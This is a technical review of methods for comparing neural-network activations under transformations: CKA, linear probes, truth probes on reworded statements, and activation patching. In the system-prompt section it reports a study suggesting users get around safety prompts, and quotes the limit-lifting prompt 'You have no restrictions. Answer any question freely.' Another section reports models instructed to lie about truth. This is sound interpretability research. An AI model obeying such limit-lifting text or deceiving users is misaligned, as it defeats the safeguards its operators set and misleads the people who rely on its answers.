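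Schlesinger and colleagues measured this effect by computing 1 − CKA between the raw pixels of the original and rotated images. A quarter turn only reorders the pixels, so the result must be 0. At other angles, any value above 0 comes from the rotation procedure. They compared these values with those for the activations of a convolutional layer designed to be equivariant to 16 rotations, using 128 handwritten digits on a 29 × 29 grid.

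| Rotation | 1 − CKA, raw pixels | 1 − CKA, layer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 22.5° and equivalent angles | 0.00011 | 0.00032 |
| 45° and equivalent angles | 0.00013 | 0.00054 |
| 67.5° and equivalent angles | 0.00011 | 0.00026 |

The layer amplified the pixel error about threefold. Both errors fell to zero, to five decimal places, on a 113 × 113 grid, so they came from the sampling and not from irregular behaviour in the layer.

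The errors were much larger at angles the networks were not designed for, peaking at 0.04 for a network built for 16 rotations and at 0.51 for one built for none. These peaks are roughly 300 to 4,000 times the error in the raw pixels, so interpolation can't account for them.

The control takes little compute and is worth running for any transformation that resamples an image. It has to use the same measure as the main comparison, because a small effect on CKA doesn't mean the resampling did little damage.

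### Why CKA misses aliasing

In the same paper, Schlesinger and colleagues show how much the measures can differ. They rotated 256 images by 2 radians (about 115°) and recorded a steerable network's activations. Because the network's design specifies how the activations should change, they could calculate the true error, ‖φ(g(x)) − ρ(g)φ(x)‖ / ‖ρ(g)φ(x)‖. They then made the activation grid coarser by dropping positions, which causes aliasing, and tried the usual remedy of blurring the grid first.

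| Condition | True error | Linear CKA | Linear CKA, shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90° | 0 | 1.0000 | 0.0729 |
| Full grid | 0.134 | 0.9994 | 0.0722 |
| Positions dropped | 0.217 | 0.9995 | 0.0727 |
| Blurred, then positions dropped | 0.153 | 0.9989 | 0.0432 |

Dropping positions raised the true error by 62%, and blurring before dropping them removed most of the increase. CKA stayed near 0.999 throughout, but it rose slightly when aliasing occurred and was lowest when blurring was used.

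Shuffled pairs scored only about 0.07, so CKA was not high for everything. Interpolation and aliasing change every activation a little but leave the similarities between images almost unchanged. Squaring also makes small errors look smaller, so an error of 0.134 in length becomes 0.018 in squared length.

CKA can therefore be 0.999 even when there is measurable, irreversible damage. Detecting that damage requires either a measure that undoes the expected change and then compares activations directly, such as the Lie derivative, or a reverse map scored separately for each neuron.

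### What each measure detects

The table applies once the researcher has checked each score against shuffled pairs. "Assumed rule" means the change in the activations that the researcher specifies in advance.

| Measure | Invariance | Re-encoding | Lost information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct distance | Yes | No | No |
| Normalised mutual information | Not distinguished from re-encoding | Any one-to-one change, including scrambles | Yes, but only with few possible activations |
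| Linear CKA | Not distinguished from rotation | Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling | Only if the loss changes the similarities between inputs substantially |
| SEIS | Yes | Only linear changes across grid positions | Yes, but mistakes recombined channels for loss |
| Channel matching | Yes, after transforming the grid | Only if each channel matches one other channel | No, a low score may also mean mixing |
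| Lie derivative | Yes, if the assumed rule is no change | Only if the change follows the assumed rule | Detects aliasing, but not loss that follows the assumed rule |

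## Linear probes carried from original to transformed inputs

A linear probe lets researchers follow one piece of information in a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is true, whereas similarity scores cover everything in an activation. Alain and Bengio compute softmax(hW + b), where h is a layer's activation, and learn W and b from labelled examples. With two classes, the probe reduces to a score h·w + b, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. The vector w is the probe's direction.

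In ResNet-50, their probes' error in naming the object fell from 0.94 after the first residual block to 0.31 after the last. Later layers can't contain more information about the image than earlier ones, so the error fell because the information became easier to extract with a linear classifier.

Most of the studies below report AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

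### Transfer, retraining and detection

Paired activations allow three experiments with probes.

- Transfer: train a probe on original activations and test it on transformed ones.
- Retraining: train a new probe on transformed activations and test it on other transformed activations.
- Detection: train a probe to tell original activations from transformed ones.

The original and transformed versions of an input have to be either both in the training set or both in the test set. Otherwise a probe can score well just because it was trained on the other versions of the test inputs.

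| Transfer | Retraining | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The probe's direction is stable |
| Fails | Works | Re-encoding: the label is readable in another direction |
| Fails | Fails | The label is not linearly readable at this layer |

With enough training data, a new probe trained on the transformed inputs should do at least as well on them as a probe carried over from the original inputs, because the carried-over probe is one of the linear functions that training could find. If the new probe does worse, its training set is probably too small or its regularisation too strong.

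In the running example, suppose the task is to tell input 3 from input 4. Their original activations are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the probe uses only neuron 2, with w = (0, 1) and b = 0.

| Version | Input 3 | Input 4 | Scores of the old probe | Retrained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 and 0 | (−1, 0) |
| Stretched | (0, 4) | (0, −4) | 4 and −4 | (0, 1) |
| Flattened | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | None works |

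The old probe fails in exactly the same way on the rotated and flattened versions. Retraining the probe distinguishes the two cases, because a new probe on neuron 1 works after the rotation but no probe works after the flattening. Linear CKA was 0.97 for the flattened version.

A rotation by 180° would give the old probe scores of −1 and 1, and an AUC of 0. An AUC well below chance is therefore a sign that the label is still readable, since reversing the probe's sign would raise the AUC well above chance.

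A linear detector mostly measures whether the mean has moved. The original and rotated activations are both symmetric around the origin, so the detector has an AUC of 0.5 whatever direction it uses, even though every activation has changed. Adding (10, 10) to the rotated activations makes detection perfect. Chance-level detection is therefore weak evidence of invariance. A probe can still transfer successfully when detection is perfect, because the shift may be perpendicular to the probe's direction.

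### Truth probes on reworded statements

Many language-model studies train probes to separate true statements from false ones. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether this separation survives superficial changes to the statements. They added typos and punctuation noise to the statements, negated them, translated them into French and Spanish, and changed their word order to imitate the film character Yoda. They tested ten models on four datasets, using the activation of each statement's final token.

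Haller and colleagues trained and tested their probes on altered statements, so this is the retraining experiment. On simple factual statements, linear and nonlinear probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started with an AUC of at least 0.96. AUC fell as the altered statements became less predictable to the model. Haller and colleagues used this predictability to measure how much the statements differed from the training text. AUC fell at a similar rate on questions the model answered correctly in their original form.

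Translation lowered AUC considerably without making the text less predictable, so unfamiliar wording can't fully explain the drop. Negation hardly affected the nonlinear probes, although earlier work had found that truth probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones. Haller and colleagues conclude that the trained probe causes that failure, which the table above classifies as re-encoding.

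The paper summarises robustness as a "standardized slope" of AUC against predictability, which is hard to use. With one predictor, a fully standardised slope is a correlation and can't go below −1, but the value for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU's exam questions is −1.76. A later comparison gives −0.53 for the same model, probe type and dataset.

Haller and colleagues interpret the falling AUC as brittle knowledge, but heavy typos can also make a name unrecognisable, so that the input no longer contains the information. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, shows how much such missing information can matter. He trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and probed them for the studies' total precision. On a different kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which looks like a worse representation.

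Garg then calculated a floor, the best R² possible from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the best possible from the whole input. He scored the probe by

(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the score went from 0.78 to 0.82. The model was using the available information as well as before. For misspelled statements, the ceiling would be how well someone who knows the facts could still judge them.

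### Transfer to paraphrases

Results on paraphrases conflict. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) took an honesty direction trained on questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, and tested it on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions. AUC fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five model architectures.

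Replacing a few words did about as much damage as translating the question into another language and back (0.587 against 0.579 for Llama 3.1 8B). The direction may therefore have picked up something specific to the original questions. If it depended on meaning and gradually failed as the wording changed, replacing a few words should have done less damage. These models had also been fine-tuned on incorrect answers, so the result may not apply to ordinary models.

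By contrast, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report an AUC of 0.926 on unseen paraphrases of TruthfulQA answers. They made five versions of each answer and held out whole questions, so the training data could contain the same five styles of rewording as the test data. This may have made their test easier than training a probe on the original wording and testing it on paraphrases.

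### The same statement under an instruction

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, kept the statement the same and changed the text around it. They compared "The city of Paris is in France." with a prompt that had "Is the following correct?" before the same sentence and "Answer:" after it.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probe directions for simple facts with and without the instruction were almost perpendicular. When Poulis and colleagues applied probes trained without the instruction to prompts that included it, accuracy fell sharply at some layers. The information was still present in at least one late layer, layer 25, where a probe trained on one-step arithmetic under the instruction reached an average AUC of 1.0 on the factual statements. Probes trained under differently worded instructions were closely aligned with each other, so the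 large change came from adding an instruction, not from its wording.

The two prompts end in different tokens, a full stop and a colon, which could have caused the change. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), moving a probe to another token position worked in Gemma-2-2b-it but gave near-chance results in Llama-3.2-3b. Poulis and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with a full stop in place of the colon, and the results were consistent in the layers where truth becomes readable.

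They also found a clear case of inversion. From layer 4, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on new statements of that form. On negated statements, its AUC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, and it worked properly only in the middle layers. The early probe probably detects whether the city and the country belong together. Adding "not" reverses the statement's truth but leaves that association unchanged. So transfer can fail because the original probe never measured the intended label, even if the transformation hasn't changed how the network encodes anything.

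### When a joint probe works

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that two kinds of input can share a truth direction even when a probe trained on one fails on the other. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, including logical and fictional truth. They failed when the model changed its answer to agree with a user and under the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", with AUCs of about 0.55. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each.

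The running example shows why joint training can succeed even when the layer stores the label differently in the two versions. The old probe is (0, 1) and the one retrained after rotation is (−1, 0). Their sum, (−1, 1), gives input 3 a score of 1 and input 4 a score of −1 in both versions, because each probe gives these inputs a score of 0 in the version it wasn't trained on. A layer with thousands of neurons allows many such combinations, so a successful joint probe is useful for detection but weak evidence of a shared encoding.

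Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern between datasets. A probe trained on TruthfulQA had an AUC between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset of correct and invented answers, while a retrained probe reached 0.99. Training on several other datasets raised Mistral-7B's average AUC on three further datasets from 0.394 to 0.806, but raised GPT-2's only from 0.500 to 0.503.

The cosine between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions was only 0.08 in absolute value. Perpendicular directions might seem to imply chance performance, but AUCs as low as 0.18 are far from chance. Ying and colleagues offer a better measure, which weights the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

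w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B).

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test inputs. In the original activations of the running example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their scores have a correlation of (8 − 2)/(8 + 2) = 0.6. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

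### Moving a probe with a fitted map

A fitted map can adapt a probe to transformed inputs without new labels. Suppose a reverse map V takes the transformed-input activations Y back to the original activations X, so that X ≈ YV. Applying the old probe w to YV is the same as applying the direction Vw to Y, because (YV)w = Y(Vw). If Vw works on Y where w failed, the direction that encodes the label has changed in a way that the map for the whole activation captures.

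A map that fits the activations more closely doesn't necessarily transfer a probe better. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) carried probes between different language models, using maps fitted on 600 unlabelled sentences. Procrustes alignment fitted the activations less closely than ridge regression but gave a higher AUC on six of seven tasks. The difference exceeded 0.02 on only two of them.

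They attribute this to uneven shrinkage, which changes the probe's direction. In the rotated version of the running example, the correct replacement for a probe (1, 1) is (−1, 1), but a ridge map with λ = 2 gives (−0.5, 0.8).

Transfer also depends on the type of probe. Logistic regression can put large weights on directions with little variance, which helps on the original activations but makes the probe fragile. Using the difference between the two class means as w avoids this. Alpman and Altun found that this probe transferred better than logistic regression on a test of unsafe prompts (AUC 0.97 against 0.91) and on judging the difficulty of mathematics problems (0.78 against 0.70). These results come from pairs of networks, but they are a good reason to try both kinds of probe before attributing a failed transfer to the transformation.

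### A shifted mean

A probe can also fail because the transformation shifts every activation by the same amount. If it adds (10, 10) to every original activation in the running example, the old probe scores input 3 at 11 and input 4 at 9. Both scores are positive, so the probe labels both as input 3 and its accuracy is 50%, even though its direction still separates the two inputs perfectly.

Subtracting the mean of the transformed activations before applying the probe restores the scores to 1 and −1. This needs no labels, but it assumes the original and transformed sets contain the same mix of classes. Paired data meet this assumption unless the transformation changes the labels, as negation does.

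Using AUC leads to the same diagnosis, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the order of the scores. Here the AUC is 1 even before recentring. The truth-probe results above are all AUCs, so a shift common to all statements can't explain the probes' failures.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe's high accuracy may come from its capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

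| Probe on the first layer of ELMo | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the nonlinear one can memorise almost everything. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. With a linear probe, the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, had slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than the first layer but higher selectivity (31.4).

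*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on the control task can come only from the probe. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random labels, although the paper's other tests had suggested that this probe learned little by itself. Random labels still depend on which word is present, and activations contain that information, so a high control score may partly reflect how easily the probe can identify the word from the activations.

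The right control depends on what else the probe could use to make its predictions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. Shuffling the real labels within each position tests whether it does. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

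One control for paired inputs is to give each original and its transformed version the same random label, train a probe on the originals and test it on the transformed versions. Because the labels are random, any success would come from recognising individual inputs. The transfer score with real labels should be higher than the score on this control, and the main test should use inputs that were not in the training data in either version.

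### Readable but unused

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. If the next layer in the running example gives neuron 2 a weight of zero, a probe can still distinguish input 3 from input 4, even though the network's output is the same for both.

Changing activations along a probe's direction tests more directly whether the model uses that direction. Cho and colleagues added multiples of their correctness direction while Qwen2-7B answered questions. Its error rate was 0.61 with the strongest push towards incorrectness and 0.52 with the strongest push towards correctness. Adding random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. Removing the correctness direction from the activations reduced detection to chance. Cho and colleagues therefore call the direction necessary, but this result shows that the probe depends on it, not that the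 model does.

Ying and colleagues found that steering along truth directions specific to one kind of statement made their model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the direction that detected truth in all kinds slightly reduced performance. A direction that still detects truth after every rewording may therefore have little to do with how the model chooses its answers.

### What CKA and Procrustes imply about probes

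The flattened version has a CKA of 0.97, yet no probe can distinguish input 3 from input 4. A result from Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explains how both can be true. For a target z with one number per input, they fit one linear readout to predict z from X and another to predict z from Y. They measure agreement by the dot product of the two readouts' predictions.

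For CKA, fitting means maximising the readout's overlap with the target, minus a penalty on squared weights. Ignoring constants, the best weights for X are Xᵀz, so the readouts are XXᵀz and YYᵀz. Their agreement is

zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz.

If the entries of z are uncorrelated random variables with unit variance, the average agreement is tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), the numerator of linear CKA. Dividing this by the square root of the product of X's average agreement with itself and Y's average agreement with itself gives linear CKA.

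In the running example, only two independent targets contribute.

| Target, scaled to unit length | X with itself | Flattened with itself | X with flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 against input 2 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Input 3 against input 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 68 | 64 | 64 |

CKA is therefore 64/√(68 × 64) = 0.97. The distinction that no probe can recover accounts for only 4 of the 68 units in X. If the penalty is on the readout's variance instead of its weights, the average becomes the mean squared canonical correlation, which counts both distinctions equally and is 0.5 here.

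CKA corresponds to retraining a probe rather than transferring it, because the readouts for X and Y are fitted separately. It is 1 for the rotated version, even though the old probe fails there. CKA also averages over random targets, while a researcher usually cares about a particular label. A high average is weak evidence about a label that depends on low-variance directions.

Harvey and colleagues also connect Procrustes distance to readouts. Suppose that the squared entries of each set of activations sum to 1. Let P be the Procrustes distance and d the root-mean-square distance between the two readouts. Then

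P⁴/R ≤ d² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R,

where R is roughly the number of directions over which XXᵀ and YYᵀ differ. A small P guarantees a small d. The reverse holds only if R is small. With R = 100, d can't exceed 0.2 even when P is as large as possible, because the differences are spread over so many directions that each random target picks up little of them.

### Matching readouts with different neurons

Readouts can agree even when individual neurons produce them in different ways. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. Some of the networks had an extra training objective that pushed neurons to specialise in single digits, and accuracy stayed at about 98.5%.

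The comparison of how the neurons were organised treated each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its responses to different images. The score, based on Gromov–Wasserstein distance, is high when the distances between neurons have a similar pattern in both networks. The table compares each group with the ordinary networks, using 20 training runs per group.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
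|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of neuron organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The differences in the first three rows were not statistically significant. But the specialised networks were worse at recognising heavily blurred digits, with an accuracy of 0.282 against 0.318.

This insensitivity follows from ignoring rotations. Rotating the running example by 45° turns two neurons that each respond to one pair of inputs into two that each respond to all four, but CKA stays at 1. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) goes further and compares only content, so two representations match if, given either one, the other adds no information about the input. The rotated and stretched versions match the original by this definition, but the flattened version does not.

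Within one network, researchers can also check individual neurons directly, which is useful because the next layer's weights do not adapt to the transformation. If the next layer takes input from neuron 2 but not neuron 1, it cannot use information about the label that has moved to neuron 1, even if a retrained probe can accurately decode it there.

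## Language models given altered text and system prompts

Altered text often has a different number of tokens, so researchers have to decide how to pair the rows of X and Y. This choice affects both the score and its meaning.

### Matching tokens between versions

If a typo splits the first word into two tokens instead of one, every later token moves down a row, and a row-by-row comparison pairs each word with its neighbour. Researchers use several kinds of rows to deal with this mismatch.

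- Shared tokens work when only the surrounding text changes, as with a new system prompt. The score then measures whether the relations between those tokens have changed.
- The last token gives one row per text. The model predicts the next token from it, so the comparison is about what the model is ready to write. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such rows to compute CKA between chemistry questions in different languages. The two versions should end in the same token, such as the colon after "Answer".
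- Mean pooling covers the whole text, but mixes what the model computed early with what it computed late.
- Word alignment software can pair the words of two translations, with the average over a word's tokens as its row. The score then depends on how the model represents individual words in context.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) computed last-layer CKA for the same translated sentences in three of these ways. It compared separate models, each trained on one language, so scores within a single network may differ in size. The table shows averages over 36 language pairs.

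| Rows | CKA, true pairs | CKA, shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence averages | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Sentence averages with more weight on later tokens | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Aligned words | 0.38 | 0.03 |

A reader who saw only the first or the last row would get a very different impression of how similar the models are.

In most current language models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. If each row is a token and the first edit comes halfway through a text, the first half of the rows are identical in X and Y, and they raise the score whatever the edit does to the rest. System prompts avoid this problem because they come before the query and can affect all of its tokens.

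### The same queries under different system prompts

*The System Prompt Illusion* covers 17 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received the same 100 queries without a system prompt and with each of 20 system prompts. The study used linear CKA to compare each run that had a system prompt with the run that had none, at every layer. It defines a prompt's penetration as the share of layers with an average CKA below 0.95.

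| Category | Example | Penetration, 14 models up to 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
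| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

Prompt length doesn't explain the order, since the safety prompts averaged 15.0 tokens and the persona prompts 13.8. The gap also appeared in the largest models. In LLaMA-3.1-70B, persona prompts reached 81.5% of layers and safety prompts 9.1%. The study concludes that models register safety prompts but do not act on them deeply, and suggests this explains why users can often get around them.

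The percentages are less certain than the order of the categories. The study computes CKA on the tokens of one query at a time. A one-sentence query has perhaps 10 to 30 tokens, while the layers have from about 1,500 to 8,200 neurons. Ordinary CKA tends to be too high with so few tokens, and averaging over 100 queries doesn't remove a bias they all share. The study cites work on correcting CKA for small samples but doesn't describe using a correction, so true penetration may be higher. The bias is less likely to have changed the order of the categories, because all of them used the same queries.

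The threshold of 0.95 is about 16 standard deviations below the CKA expected without any change, which the study reports as 0.997 ± 0.003. The study gives the distance as about 300 standard deviations, which doesn't match its own figures. The ranking of the models stayed almost the same for thresholds between 0.90 and 0.99.

### A shift that CKA can't detect

A more serious problem is that a CKA near 1 doesn't mean a safety prompt had little effect. The study proves that if Y = X + E, with X and Y centred, then

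1 − CKA ≤ 2‖E‖² / ‖XᵀX‖ + smaller terms.

CKA can therefore fall below 0.95 only if ‖E‖² is at least about 2.5% of ‖XᵀX‖. But centring removes any shift that all tokens share, so a safety prompt could move every activation a long way and leave CKA at 1. In Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiments, shared shifts were the largest part of the effect of instructions.

Such a shift could also be enough to change behaviour. The study itself cites earlier work in which refusal depended on a single direction in activation space. Its own probes, which received the difference between activations with and without a prompt, named the prompt's category with an average accuracy of 97.8%, so safety prompts clearly do change the activations. (The study doesn't mention holding out whole prompts, so the probes may have learned to recognise 19 individual prompts instead of five categories.)

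The checks with other measures are inconclusive. CKA had a correlation of 0.99 with Procrustes distance, but both ignore shared shifts and rotations. CKA's correlation with the cosine between activations was only 0.03. The study treats cosine as a negative control, although cosine responds to the changes that CKA and Procrustes distance ignore.

The same limitation affects the study's claim that restrictive and permissive instructions use identical computational pathways. The permissive prompt was "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." For each kind of prompt, the study used CKA to compare each layer's activations with and without the prompt. The layer-by-layer CKA curves for permissive and restrictive prompts had an average correlation of 0.997, which means that CKA falls at the same layers for both. The two kinds of prompt could still move the activations in opposite directions.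 Comparing their average shifts directly would test this.

In the study's own data, too, a model's answers can evidently change a great deal while CKA stays above 0.95 in nearly every layer. The study used word overlap to measure how much each model's answers differed across the 20 prompts. Models with higher penetration gave more varied answers (Spearman correlation 0.76). But SmolLM2-1.7B scored 0.493 for variety even though only 4.2% of its layers fell below the threshold. OLMo-2-7B scored 0.683, with 68.8% of its layers below the threshold.

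### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a difference between activations affects the output. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes it as a five-step procedure that overwrites activations in a "target" run with activations from a "source" run.

1. Run the model on the source input and save the activation at one layer and token.
2. Run the model on the target input.
3. When this run reaches the chosen layer and token, replace its activation with the saved one.
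4. Let the later layers continue from there, and compare the output with that of the unpatched target run.
5. Repeat with a control activation, for example from an unrelated input.

Inserting an activation from the original run into the transformed run tests whether that activation can restore the original output. Inserting an activation from the transformed run into the original run tests whether it can cause the changed output.

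The flattened version of the running example has a CKA of 0.97 whether or not later layers use the lost neuron. If they use it to distinguish input 3 from input 4, patching the original activation of input 3 into the flattened run restores the right answer. If they don't use it, the patch has no effect.

*The System Prompt Illusion* used patching to check its CKA results. It ran each model with a system prompt but substituted activations from a run without one, in either the five layers with the lowest CKA or the five with the highest. It then measured the share of output lines that looked like code on ten programming requests. Patching the low-CKA layers changed this share more in 16 of 17 models. In the three largest models, patching the low-CKA layers changed the share by over 0.42, while patching the high-CKA layers changed it by under 0.03.

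This evidence is weaker than it seems. Replacing an activation with a nearly identical one can hardly change the output, so patching high-CKA layers would usually have less effect than patching low-CKA layers, even if the prompt worked mainly through a few small changes. The test measured code formatting, so it also provides no evidence about safety prompts. Patching activations on harmful requests and measuring refusals would test the study's main conclusion directly.

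### Prompts that reverse true and false

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told models either to answer honestly or to lie about whether statements were true. For each prompt and layer, they computed the direction from the average activation of false statements to that of true ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two prompts' directions were nearly parallel in early layers. They began to separate at around layer 9, became perpendicular, and were almost opposite in later layers.

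Yang and colleagues describe this as a rotation, but a simpler process could produce the same cosines. Suppose a layer represents whether the statement is true in one direction, with strength t, and which answer the model will give in a perpendicular direction, with strength s. Lying reverses only the answer. The cosine between the honest and lying directions is then

(t² − s²) / (t² + s²).

It starts at 1 before the model has chosen an answer, passes through 0 when the two strengths are equal, and approaches −1 when the answer dominates. This can happen without either direction rotating. Yang and colleagues kept only trials in which the model followed the instruction, so the lying answers were always the reverse of the honest ones.

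In this account, lying reverses the sign of the activations' component along one direction and changes nothing else. This is a reflection, so CKA across statements would be 1 at every layer even though the model gives the opposite answer each time.

Yang and colleagues also patched attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They replaced a head's output in the honest run with its average output in the lying run. Most heads had almost no effect on the answer. Patching a handful of middle-layer heads together produced most of the change in behaviour, and the change in direction grew along with it. Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues point out that this suggests the two changes have a common cause, not that the change in direction causes the lie.

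### Misspelled, substituted and shuffled text

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, damaged 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways. They replaced characters at random or with those on neighbouring keys, replaced tokens or words at random, replaced words with synonyms, or shuffled the tokens within one continuous stretch of text. The table gives the effects on GPT-2 at a damage rate of 30%. Output divergence is the edit distance between the texts generated from the clean and damaged passages, divided by the length of the longer text. Prediction loss is the negative log-likelihood per token, which was 3.92 for clean text.

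| Damage | Output divergence | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

The two measures of behaviour already disagree. Random characters changed the generated text most, but random tokens raised the prediction loss most.

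To compute CKA, Chan and colleagues cut every passage to 128 tokens and used the tokens as rows. They removed the five neurons with the highest variance in the clean activations, because a few high-variance neurons can dominate the score. Random characters and typos gave the lowest CKA, while shuffling left it comparatively high.

Both results are hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that damaged characters change how the text splits into tokens, so the low scores partly come from comparing different words. Cutting both versions to 128 tokens makes the matrices the same size but doesn't make their content match. Only the random-token and shuffling alterations keep the number of tokens the same.

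The high score for shuffling has a different cause, which the paper doesn't discuss. In GPT-2, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so tokens before the shuffled stretch keep the same activations. If the stretch covers 30% of the passage and is equally likely to be anywhere, on average 35% of the tokens come before it. When each token has a 30% chance of replacement, only two or three tokens on average come before the first change. Scoring only the tokens after the first change would make the comparison fairer.

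The clearest CKA result compares random token replacement with HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose harmful tokens. HotFlip lowered CKA more and raised prediction loss further, to 11.03 compared with 8.52 for random tokens. The edited positions and the number of tokens were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from which tokens HotFlip chose.

Chan and colleagues also estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which activations vary locally. For each token, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour, r₂, by the distance to its nearest, r₁. The estimate is

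d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁).

If the second neighbour is always 10% further away than the first, the dimension d is about 10, and if it is 5% further, d is about 20. At higher damage rates, random characters and typos lowered the dimension in early layers, but random tokens raised it. This is probably because damaged words break into a limited set of short pieces, while random tokens come from the whole vocabulary. CKA fell in both cases, so it did not show this difference.

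A larger internal change did not always mean worse predictions. Random tokens changed the intrinsic dimension more in GPT-2 models than in Qwen2.5 models, but at the 30% rate, prediction loss rose by 0.86 less in the GPT-2 models.

Chan and colleagues then patched the clean outputs of individual attention heads into runs on damaged text. They did this only for random tokens and shuffling, because patching requires matching positions. For an output measure O, they report

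recovery = 100 × (O patched − O damaged) / (O clean − O damaged).

For example, a patch that lowered the loss from 8.57 to 8.00 would recover about 12% of the damage.

Recovery was highest for heads that tend to copy, where attending to a word makes the model more likely to produce it. With random tokens, copying had a correlation of 0.74 with recovery but only 0.13 with how much more widely a head spread its attention. For induction heads, which attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the same text, the correlations were −0.15 and 0.57. So the heads whose attention changed most were generally not the most useful ones to repair. The result for copying heads held after accounting for layer and weight size, but the reason may be that these heads influence the output more than others do.

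### Translated sentences in one model

Translation changes every word but should keep the meaning, so it can test whether a model has a shared representation. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) trained small eight-layer models on pairs of languages and computed CKA between averaged activations for translated sentences. Similarity was highest in the first few layers. It was only slightly higher than between two models each trained on one language, so sharing a network accounted for little of the similarity. Most of their Procrustes experiments aligned separate models. Within a bilingual model, the same alignment improved only grammatical parsing.

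Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, compared activations for English and Finnish sentences at all 24 layers of models with 1.4 billion parameters. The cosine between translations rose sharply between layers 4 and 6 and fell after layer 22. The cosine between unrelated English and Finnish sentences followed the same pattern. Much of the rise therefore came from all activations moving into a small region. Translations had a higher cosine than unrelated sentences even in an untrained model, perhaps because they share names and numbers.

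PWCCA gave better evidence. Leino and Tiedemann used 20,000 sentence pairs for 2,048 neurons, enough to avoid the automatic perfect scores described earlier. The score rose quickly in the early middle layers and stayed near 0.7 until layer 22, well above the scores for shuffled pairs and for the untrained model. Including up to 5% translated sentence pairs in the training data made no clear difference to the score.

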